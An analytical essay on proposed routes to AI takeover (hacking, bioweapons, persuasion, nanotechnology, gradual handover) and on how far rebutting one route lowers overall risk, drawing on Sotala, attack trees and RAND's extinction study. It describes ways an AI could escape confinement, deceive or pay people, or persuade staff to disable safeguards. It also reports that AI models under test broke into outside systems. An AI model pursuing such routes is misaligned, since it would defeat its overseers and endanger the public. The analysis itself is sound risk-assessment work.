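# Many possible routes to AI takeover, and what rebutting one of them shows

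## What do proponents and skeptics disagree about?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain control that humans cannot win back. People who take the possibility seriously often illustrate it with a route, a sequence of actions by which an AI system could take over, such as breaking into critical computer networks or helping to release a pathogen. Skeptics often reply with reasons the route would fail. This is a piecemeal rebuttal, an argument against one specific route that does not directly address the others. How much it should lower estimates of the overall risk depends on what other routes exist and how much they have in common with the one it refutes.

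The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Many readers wanted to know how extinction would happen. Coxon admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times.

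### The typical exchange

The debate usually cycles through proposed routes to takeover and rebuttals of each, and Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026), a CNN wire story, shows nearly the whole cycle. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, suggested that a much smarter AI could trick a human into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, answered that a design is a long way from a working pathogen, and that law enforcement and supply-chain controls are already obstacles. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent proponent of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, raised the possibility of self-replicating robots. The story countered that Elon Musk cannot get his Optimus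 robots to market on schedule. On nuclear weapons, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet.

Soares replied that it hardly matters whether an AI could seize existing nuclear weapons, because he worries about a system that "can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something better. Xing called this kind of appeal "handwaving". Someone then usually offers a new scenario, and the argument starts again.

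When a skeptic explains why a proposed route to AI takeover, such as nanobots, is implausible, proponents often reply that their argument never depended on that route. To skeptics, this looks like a refusal to engage. Proponents often answer with an analogy to chess, in which a beginner playing Magnus Carlsen can be sure of losing without knowing which moves Carlsen will use to win.

"You're missing the point" can mean that other routes remain open, or that a sufficiently capable opponent will find some route, whether or not anyone has listed it. The chess analogy supports the second claim. It depends only on the opponent's ability, so it is no weaker if nobody can name another route. The first claim does require actual alternatives, and Kaj Sotala has done the most to lay them out.

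### Sotala's "A or B or C"

*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) answers critics who said the case for AI risk requires a whole chain of events: the AI escapes, grows powerful enough to take over, and does so before anyone notices. Sotala replied that several pathways would each be sufficient, so blocking one is not enough. He described four ways an AI could gain a decisive advantage. Computing hardware might run so far ahead of software that a new algorithm could immediately run on thousands or millions of machines. AIs might design ever faster hardware for themselves. They might also design ever smarter successors. Or people might gradually hand over work to machines that do it more cheaply, until AI systems run large parts of society. He added that these pathways can reinforce one another.

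Two years later, Sotala (2018) explained in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* why he wanted to get away from the standard story, in which a research group builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Concentrating on one story makes people overlook the others, and it invites the complaint that the story has many burdensome details, which Sotala thought was correct. Each added detail is one more thing that has to come true, so a vivid story is less probable than the bare claim it illustrates. He proposed replacing the conjunctive claim, which needs A and B and C together, with a disjunctive one of the form "A or B or C could happen, and any one of them would be bad". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also describes several pathways to humanity's destruction, on the ground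 that a single story brings in assumptions that the harm does not require.

Sotala sorted his alternatives under five headings:

| Question | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| How great is the AI's advantage? | Decisive; major |
| How capable is it when it stops cooperating? | Anywhere from very low to very high |
| Where does its capability come from? | A gradual handover of power to AIs; the takeoff of an individual AI (through surplus hardware, ever faster hardware or ever smarter successors); a collective takeoff; crucial capabilities (social manipulation, cyberwarfare, biowarfare, something else) |
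| How does it come to act freely? | Escape (by social manipulation or a technical weakness); voluntary release (for economic, criminal or ethical reasons, from desperation, or from confidence in its weakness or its values); officially confined but in control in practice |
| How many AIs? | One; several |

"Crucial capabilities" is his term for the abilities that a takeover or catastrophe would require. An AI could have those and be mediocre at everything else, so he rejected the objection that intelligence has no single scale on which a machine could be "super". The entry "something else" is a placeholder for routes that nobody has described.

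Picking one entry from each row gives a scenario, and Sotala worked out four. In the classic takeover, a single AI improves itself explosively, escapes and attacks. In the gradual one, companies and governments turn functions over to many AI systems because doing so benefits them, and then find that too much depends on those systems. In "the wars of the desperate AIs", many weak systems attack early despite poor odds, because each expects a more capable rival to take over first if it waits. In the last, a corporation follows its advisory AI's strategy until the corporation is the dominant world power. A proof that no AI could break out of a secure data center would rule out the classic takeover but not the gradual one, which involves no escape.

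The finest entries in the table give 324 combinations, leaving out the row on capability, which is a sliding scale. That number should not impress anyone much, because many of the combinations differ in a single detail and would succeed or fail together, and fitting into a table doesn't make any of them likely. The rows are also joined by "and", which the slogan "A or B or C" tends to obscure. The AI needs both some source of capability and some freedom to act, whichever entries supply them. When Sotala shared the 2016 posts on the forum LessWrong under the title *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a skeptic made a related complaint, that Sotala had left out a great many things a takeover requires.

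Which routes belong on the list depends on whether the AI needs a decisive or only a major strategic advantage. A decisive strategic advantage, a term Sotala took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is enough for complete domination of the world. Sotala added the major strategic advantage, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, defined as ten million deaths or more. He wanted the lower threshold because an AI with rivals might have its best chance if it acted before it could win outright, and it might want only enough room to fend off other AIs. The lower threshold adds many more routes, but some of them end with ten million people dead and the AI defeated, which is a catastrophe but not a takeover. Sotala suggested that such a catastrophe could still leave institutions too shaken to coordinate, so that the next out-of-control system does worse damage. Anyone who counts these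 routes toward takeover has to include that extra step.

### A burglary, with AND and OR

Sotala opens the full chapter (also available in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024) with computer security expert Bruce Schneier's "security mindset", the habit of looking at a system and asking how a determined attacker would get in. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) introduced a notation for this, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath. A point in the diagram is an OR node if any one of the items below it is enough, and an AND node if the attacker needs all of them.

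His example is a safe. With a house around it, it becomes a burglary:

- Steal what is in the safe (AND)
  - Get into the house (OR)
    - Through a door
    - Through a window
  - Open the safe (OR)
    - Pick the lock
    - Cut it open
    - Have installed it badly in the first place
    - Learn the combination (OR)
      - Find it written down
      - Get it from the owner, for instance by a bribe

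To evaluate the tree, one marks each item at the bottom as possible or impossible and works upward. An OR node is possible if anything beneath it is, and an AND node only if everything beneath it is. In Schneier's illustration, the two possible ways into the safe are cutting it open and bribing the owner, so a better lock would not prevent the theft. Making the house impossible to enter would prevent it, because every route requires getting inside. Entry to the house is a shared prerequisite, a condition that several routes need.

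Each piecemeal rebuttal of AI takeover addresses one route, while a takeover needs only one route to succeed. Such rebuttals can still be worth something, as Schneier's attack tree for a safe shows when it includes prices. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If that person is paid more, so that the bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest attack rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, presumably because the thief now hires thugs to make threats instead.

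Schneier also granted that there is always a chance an attack tree is missing an attack, and advised having other people add to it over several months. He found that people tend to worry about the wrong branch. For example, they argued about key length in the e-mail encryption program PGP, when there were much easier ways to read a message than breaking the cipher.

Engineers had been drawing similar diagrams for accidents since the 1960s, when Bell Labs introduced fault trees, according to *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023). Anyone applying the method to AI soon has to decide which gate goes where. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) labels some gates "AND/OR?" where the modelers could not tell which combination of measures would make a superintelligence's goals safe. People also disagree about the top gate. *Conjunctive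 vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Joseph Carlsmith's model, in which six conditions must all hold for a catastrophe, with one by Soares in which any of several would be enough. The page treats both as simplifications and gives a mixed case, in which disaster follows if conditions C1 and C2 are both true, or if C3 is.

### Three claims that run together

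In an argument about AI takeover, "there are many routes" can stand for any of three claims.

Proponents and skeptics can disagree about three claims. The first is that at least one route to AI takeover is possible, which a single good example would establish. The second is that a particular route is likely. This is a much stronger claim, and many proponents don't believe it about any scenario they describe. The third is that refuting one route changes the total risk little. Whether this is true depends on how much of the risk came from that route, and on whether the refutation also rules out something the other routes need.

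A person can hold any of these views without the others. Someone who thinks every route is almost certain to fail can agree that refuting one changes the total risk little, because that route added almost nothing to it. So a proponent who wins that point has not yet shown that any workable route exists. Conversely, Xing's objections to the engineered plague could be entirely correct and still establish only that this route is unlikely.

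The force of a rebuttal also depends on the scenario's purpose. If Larsen offers the plague as proof that some route to takeover exists, and the objections to it hold, he needs another proof. If he offers it to illustrate a conclusion he reached on other grounds, the objections do little to weaken that conclusion. Skeptics are irritated in part because some scenarios are presented as evidence, then treated as illustrations once somebody refutes them.

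### Takeover and extinction

The two sides also often argue about different outcomes. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes takeover as AI systems seizing power in a way that leads to human disempowerment. Takeover and extinction can each happen without the other. *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026), a Wall Street Journal explainer published in the Hindustan Times, mentions futures in which people cede control until they no longer understand their own situation, or in which AIs keep them as pets. Conversely, if a person used an AI to design a pathogen that killed everyone, humans would go extinct without any AI taking control.

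Some well-known rebuttals mainly address extinction, which an AI takeover would not require. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND asked whether an AI could kill every last person and concluded that it would not be easy. A pathogen that spared a few remote islands would fail to kill everyone, but the survivors might still be unable to contest an AI's control. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a column that relies on Vermeer, also focuses on extinction in its headline and in the RAND work it cites. The columnist separately argues that humans can control AI systems if they bother to, which would count against takeover too.

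Soares thinks an AI takeover would lead to human extinction. He argues that an AI that wanted more computers and did not care about people would remake the world into one they cannot survive in. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats people's survival after a takeover as a further question about the AI's motives. Preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources available to a victorious AI, so even a faint preference for keeping humans alive could be enough. That preference might not be enough if the AI were impatient and a month's delay to its industrial expansion would lose it much more than one part in a million of what it valued. A large fraction of humanity could then die in the expansion. This disagreement does not affect how hard the takeover itself would be.

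### The best reason on each side

The proponents' best argument is that a defender, like a homeowner guarding against burglary, has to deal with every open path, including those nobody has identified, while an attacker needs only one. The routes people discuss are the ones that came to mind and made a good story, so showing that those would fail is weak evidence that the rest would too.

The skeptics' best argument is that a warning cannot be shown to be wrong if it survives the refutation of every example. Khlaaf makes this point about falsifiability, and Vermeer says that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies". Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* makes a practical objection, that warnings without a specific pathway cause general alarm but give people no action to take. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop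 of people who do want to model these risks, similarly acknowledges that existing accounts of catastrophic pathways are hard to use for deciding which safeguards to prioritize.

Skeptics also make arguments that apply to many routes at once. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalog of each side's reasoning, includes the arguments that developers will build advanced AI gradually and add controls as they go, and that physical constraints would slow any self-improving system. If those arguments are right, they count against every scenario that needs a sudden leap in capability, though Sotala's gradual handover does not need one.

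## How well do rebuttals of single routes hold up?

A rebuttal can go out of date within months if it relies on what AI systems cannot yet do, because a new model may be able to do it. Skeptics also give reasons that concern laboratories, materials or human stubbornness, which change slowly if at all. Hacking, bioweapons, persuasion and self-replicating nanotechnology are fair test cases because proponents have proposed all four as routes to takeover, skeptics have answered all four, and there is now some evidence for checking those answers.

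### Hacking

In the hacking route, an AI system breaks into computers faster than people can secure them. It copies itself onto machines its developers do not control, steals money and secrets, and gets into the networks that run banks, hospitals and power grids. In some versions it then blackmails governments, while in others it only makes itself impossible to shut down.

Until recently, a skeptic could answer that AI systems were not good enough at hacking, but OpenAI no longer believes this about its own models. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards that go with them, at levels that include High and Critical. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or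 plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level. On September 1 it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had, the first time it had reached that conclusion about one of its models. It released Astra two days later and repeated the rating in its *Safety overview* (2026).

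A High rating requires OpenAI to have safeguards before it releases a model, and a Critical rating requires them during development too, even if OpenAI never plans a release. The stricter rule fits a model that could attack something by itself, because the harm could then start in the developer's own tests. This had already happened in July 2026, when other OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests that the models under test were running without them.

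The rating is OpenAI's own judgment of its own model, and it assumes that Astra has "the right tools and access". Defenders can also use such a model to find flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. But OpenAI has limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities, and Axios reports that the company admits this will prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses on their own defenses. So the reply that defenders will have the same tools as attackers depends on who gets access.

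A stronger reply is that controlling computers does not give an AI control of the physical world. Khlaaf's point about nuclear facilities is one example. Servers need electricity that people generate and chips that people manufacture, and they sit in buildings that people can enter and shut down. An AI that had broken into every networked computer would still need the electricity, chips and buildings, and it could not do the physical work of maintaining them.

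The Astra rating doesn't weaken this reply, because it measures what a model can do to software. But the reply only defeats a route that consists entirely of hacking. In the terms of Schneier's attack trees, an AI needs physical control AND access to computers, and it could get physical control in ways that involve little hacking. It could pay people with stolen money, or deceive them about who they were working for. It might not need to do either if companies had already handed warehouses and power plants over to AI systems, as in Sotala's gradual scenario. Switching everything off is also a weaker defense than it sounds, because people depend on the same networks for food, money and medicine. Both sides can only guess whether people would notice in time and agree to do it.

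### Bioweapons

In Larsen's version of the bioweapons route, the AI starts the plot and tricks a human into helping. Governments and AI companies also worry about a more modest version, in which an untrained person wants to make a pathogen and a chatbot supplies the expertise. Xing's objection that a design is a long way from a working pathogen applies to both versions. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn by doing and cannot easily get from a text.

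Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public test of whether chatbots close that gap. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants got no training in the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

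The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. The AI group did no better, and both groups did far worse than anyone had predicted:

| Share completing the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

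The trial had so few successes that it could reliably have detected only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated afterward that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI help considerably lowering a novice's chances or more than doubling them. At the top of that range, AI help would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

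Other measures slightly favored the AI group. Its members were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. More of them grew cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often made mistakes in the genetic design work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because people learn tacit skills better by watching than by reading.

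This evidence supports Xing's objection fairly well. Models that outperform experts on written biology tests gave novices modest help at best in the laboratory. The trial also left out parts of the real job that would make it harder, such as obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining all the steps together.

The trial is weaker evidence about other people and other models. The models it tested are all more than a year old now, and the newest became available only partway through. Novices may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next, so a trained biologist could get more out of the same chatbot. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

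The study is also only limited evidence about Larsen's scenario. The participants were held back partly by their trouble getting good answers out of the models. In Larsen's scenario, the AI is much smarter than the person and gives the instructions, so most of that trouble would disappear. The person would still have to do the laboratory work, and would be bad at it without practice. An AI could get around this by tricking someone who already had the skill, which would depend on its ability to persuade.

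### Persuasion

An AI might persuade a whole population, as a political movement does, or it might need to persuade only a few people in the right positions, such as an engineer who can lift a restriction or an official who can sign an order. A skeptic can reply that people have firm opinions and tend to distrust machines, and that a clever argument rarely gets anyone to hand over power.

A few years ago, the skeptic could have added that AI systems were not especially persuasive. Early systems were about as persuasive as ordinary people, and one that faced professional debaters could not match them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that this is no longer true.

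Four experiments covered nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did. The AI models beat them by another 4.6 points. In a later experiment, the models beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

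The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the gap closed only when the researchers forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it answered almost instantly with nearly 300 words, against about 54 for a debater, and made roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

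The last experiment measured behavior. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised about 7 pence more per person and the AI raised about 21 pence more.

This is very little direct evidence about political power. The participants were giving a well-known charity small sums they had received for taking part, and nobody was arguing against it. Political power usually requires many people to act over a long period while opponents try to talk them out of it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that they did not test outcomes such as votes and large donations. They also note that an AI may have trouble reaching its targets, that their participants had chosen to join a paid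 survey, and that people may respond differently to someone they already know and trust.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This is good evidence that an AI could not win over a country with one conversation per person. But hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, and nobody has measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

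It is also weak evidence about whether an AI could persuade a few people in important positions. The participants who gave money had already given it by the time the effect wore off. Likewise, an engineer who is persuaded to disable a safeguard may regret it only after the safeguard is off. An average over thousands of strangers is also a poor guide to how easily the most susceptible person in a particular building could be persuaded, and an AI would look for that person. But a request to disable a safeguard should arouse far more suspicion than a request for 50 pence, and colleagues might notice. An experiment with a £1 bonus can't show which of these matters more.

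### Self-replicating nanotechnology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and later wrote a book with Soares about the danger of AI, proposed this route. The AI would build "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread around the world on the wind and kill everyone at once. He meant it as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, since a real one would presumably find something better.

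In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined whether anyone could build these nanobots. He found that Yudkowsky had coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" and that it didn't appear in the scientific literature. The closest real research was on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which uses a tiny tool to place atoms one by one, in the hope of eventually building a factory that could copy itself. The engineer Eric Drexler had laid the theoretical groundwork by the early 1990s. The Nanofactory Collaboration took up the work in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

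This research never got past the first step, which was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At that scale a tool has to bond chemically to whatever it picks up, so releasing it is hard. In one set of computer simulations, the better of two tool designs failed four times out of five, though a later paper claimed that it worked. The calculations also indicated that the tools would stick to one another. Only one team, led by Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, tried this in a laboratory. After ten months the team had a few blurry images of the diamond surface, and it needed good images to tell whether it had placed an atom. The researchers switched to silicon, which went better.

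titotal guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Yudkowsky's own forecasts had been inaccurate. In 1999 he expected the technology by 2010.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who went on to lead the AI Futures Project, replied that all this missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He argued that an amateur's failed guess was very little evidence about that, and that nobody in the 19th century could have explained how to build most of the machines of the 20th. He put the chance of some very powerful kind of nanofactory at roughly 50%, and the chance that it would be made of diamondoid at about 5%, though he said these were guesses. Titotal was over 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was physically possible. So the two largely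 agreed that diamondoid was an unpromising material and that replicators better than bacteria could exist.

Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed about how fast an AI could develop nanotechnology. In titotal's view, an AI working in secret would be limited by experiments. If it used people in a laboratory, it would move at their pace, and if it wanted an automated laboratory, it would need people to build one. Kokotajlo did not assume secrecy. He imagined an AI with an entire obedient country, where the AI would do the thinking and people would do the physical work. In reply, titotal asked whether none of those people would alert anyone, and why an AI with that much control over people would need nanotechnology.

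Yudkowsky joined the discussion in November 2023 and broadly endorsed one of the replies. He said he had mostly switched to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond lattices atom by atom. Covalent bonds are strong bonds in which atoms share electrons. The new wording avoids titotal's findings about diamond by naming a broad class of materials rather than one that people have tried to work with. It is also confusing, since the molecules in ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

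Yudkowsky and Soares give their fuller case in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* on If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book. They point out that algae are already tiny, solar-powered factories that copy themselves. Evolution built them under severe limits, because each change had to be useful by itself, so an intelligent designer should be able to do much better. On the failed attempts, they apply the disjunctive argument to engineering designs, arguing that one success is enough even if a thousand other designs fail.

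The algae show that self-replicating machines are possible, but not that such machines could also be tough, programmable and deadly, or that anyone could design them quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could do this, because they see the problem as mostly a matter of thinking and expect testing to be fairly short. Moriarty's ten months working on a diamond surface are a small piece of evidence against this view. His team was held up by preparing samples and repairing a microscope tip, and more thinking would not obviously have helped.

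They also write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", and that they deliberately chose a takeover scenario without it. On the same page, they predict that a superintelligence would most likely invent something at least as powerful. If titotal is right, that prediction is less plausible, but this doesn't undermine the book's argument. Someone who came to believe in AI takeover because of the nanobots should still become less confident.

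Responding to titotal's work, a commenter with a background in materials science said she would be surprised if nanotechnology were the only threat that engineering obstacles made very unlikely in practice, and she asked for similar investigations of others. Kokotajlo wanted those too, but he thought the nanotechnology case was little evidence of what they would find. Her inference is reasonable if proposed routes tend to share a weakness, such as an author who has never worked in a laboratory, but less so if the nanobots were just an unusually bad example.

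### Which rebuttals lasted

The rebuttals rest on six main reasons for doubt:

| Reason for doubt | Where it stands in October 2026 | Does it count against other routes? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not good enough at hacking | Overtaken by newer models | No |
| Controlling computers is not controlling the physical world | Still good, but nobody has tested it | Yes, any route that needs physical work |
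| Novices cannot do the laboratory work even with AI help | Held for mid-2025 models, in a trial that could have missed a moderate effect | Partly, where an AI would rely on unskilled people |
| AI cannot out-argue experts | Overtaken, at least in text conversations | No |
| People drift back to their old opinions | Held after single conversations | No |
| Diamond is too difficult to build with | Still good | No |

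Both of the reasons that newer models made obsolete concerned tasks an AI does entirely on a computer. Hacking tests and real attacks both take place in software, so a model that improves at one tends to improve at the other. This is less true of biology, because a written exam is a poor imitation of laboratory work.

The reasons about the physical world have held up better, perhaps partly because people test them less often. OpenAI could rate Astra's hacking ability before releasing it. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks, a laboratory and 153 volunteers for their study, and by the time they published in February 2026, the companies had newer models. As far as titotal's account goes, nobody has repeated the diamond experiments with AI help. A rebuttal that no one has checked since 2023 might be correct, but the lack of a refutation since then is only weak evidence for it.

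Several of the surviving reasons also depend on the AI having nobody to do physical work for it. Hacking alone does not let it do physical work, a pathogen needs a skilled person in a laboratory, and nanotechnology needs years of experiments. Willing or deceived people could do the work in all three cases, so these rebuttals are only as strong as the case that an AI could not recruit them. If that case is strong, it counts against all three routes. It currently rests partly on the finding that persuasion wears off within months, but an AI that can pay for an afternoon's work would not need anyone to stay persuaded for that long.

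## What did RAND find when it examined three routes to extinction?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, examines whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate heating of the planet. It is meant to be more systematic than most rebuttals of AI doom, which deal with one scenario at a time.

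Vermeer's summary in Scientific American describes a skeptical team made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 somewhere between 0 and 10%, and the team doubted that such figures were much use to policymakers. The team instead tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They expected the hypothesis to hold because people are so adaptable, numerous and spread out.

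The researchers counted only the death of every human being as extinction, so a collapse of civilization would not qualify. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They then examined how an AI might exploit three threats that people commonly regard as existential.

One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it. The word "conclusively" also makes it easier to defend, because it stands whenever the researchers cannot tell whether a scenario would kill everyone. A safety regulator would normally reverse the burden of proof and ask for evidence that the danger is absent.

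### Three different verdicts

RAND's researchers considered three ways an AI might bring about a nuclear launch: a government could give it a part in nuclear decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), they thought that strict safeguards make such a launch impossible "at present", but that this could change if AI enters the decision chain or breaks into the systems.

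The conclusion doesn't depend on those safeguards, however. Vermeer expects that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions could not reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Newer models overturned claims about hacking, but they can't overturn this argument in the same way, because better AI does not enlarge the arsenals. Vermeer assumes today's arsenals, though, and Soares worries about an AI that builds its own weapons.

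The researchers could not decide whether an engineered disease could cause extinction. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. To leave only 4,000, it would have to kill all but one person in two million. The team still thought someone could probably design pathogens that came close to this, so they were less skeptical than Xing on that point.

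RAND's researchers doubted that an AI could kill the communities that would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening. It would have to find those people after society had collapsed, when the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly have shut down. The researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length.

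Of the three routes, heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that releasing a smaller mass of these gases than the world's yearly output of plastic would leave nowhere for people to live. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis".

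The RAND researchers stopped short of calling the hypothesis false because it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in such a plan. A government could attempt it without AI. But an AI that could coordinate factories and mislead inspectors would clearly be useful, so the more serious doubt is whether anyone could keep production on that scale secret for long enough. Scientists routinely sample the atmosphere, and the warming itself would be hard to hide.

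The team rejected one route, could not settle another, and found a real threat in the last but was unsure what AI would add to it. In the Los Angeles Times column, the researchers concede that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out" but think they probably should be. That fairly summarizes the nuclear finding but is too confident about the other two. Vermeer himself wrote that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

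The researchers also warned that a capable adversary might combine methods. A disease would not need to be so lethal if another attack followed it, and the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. RAND's conclusion about nuclear weapons is therefore only that they would not be enough by themselves. How much a combination adds depends on whether each method would leave the same people alive. A remote island that escapes the worst of a nuclear war is also well placed to keep out a disease, but its isolation would not protect it from extreme global warming.

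### What Vermeer recommends

Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution. He thinks a shutdown makes sense only for people who care little about AI's benefits, and that a highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction, does not justify giving those benefits up. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the gases that heat the planet most, and watching more closely for pandemics. He also supports AI safety research, which he thinks is worthwhile even for people who do not believe in the extinction risk, because it reduces smaller and more certain harms.

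The study supports the first group of measures more directly than it supports the case against a shutdown. Those measures limit the physical means of mass killing, so they would help whether the attacker was an AI, a government or a terrorist group. But the researchers did not measure AI's benefits or estimate how likely an AI is to try to kill everyone, so someone could accept all three verdicts and still want a shutdown.

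### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

A month after the report came out, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that informs the public about threats to humanity's survival, published a reply objecting that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three fields. It argued that by choosing them, the researchers were trying to predict the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves.

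In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), Benjamin Boudreaux described a slow-moving catastrophe in which AI weakens the institutions and agency people need to live meaningful lives. This resembles Sotala's gradual handover, but it need not kill anyone, so it fell outside the later study. The study's omission of nanotechnology is more awkward. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use it to take over and wipe us out, but his team studied only threats that people already know how to create. Someone who expects an AI to invent its own weapons would learn little from the study's conclusions about the three routes.

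The researchers had good reason to choose known threats, because they could quantify them. Their conclusion about nuclear weapons is firm because people know roughly how many warheads exist and what they do. Nobody could run the same calculation for a machine that has not been designed. If the three routes were also the most promising ones, their difficulties would be some evidence against the rest. But the team picked them because people commonly regard them as existential threats, which doesn't make them the most promising routes.

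The Observatory's other main objection was that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. The Observatory argued that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It might not need much force to gain control if it could manipulate people's beliefs or hire people with stolen money.

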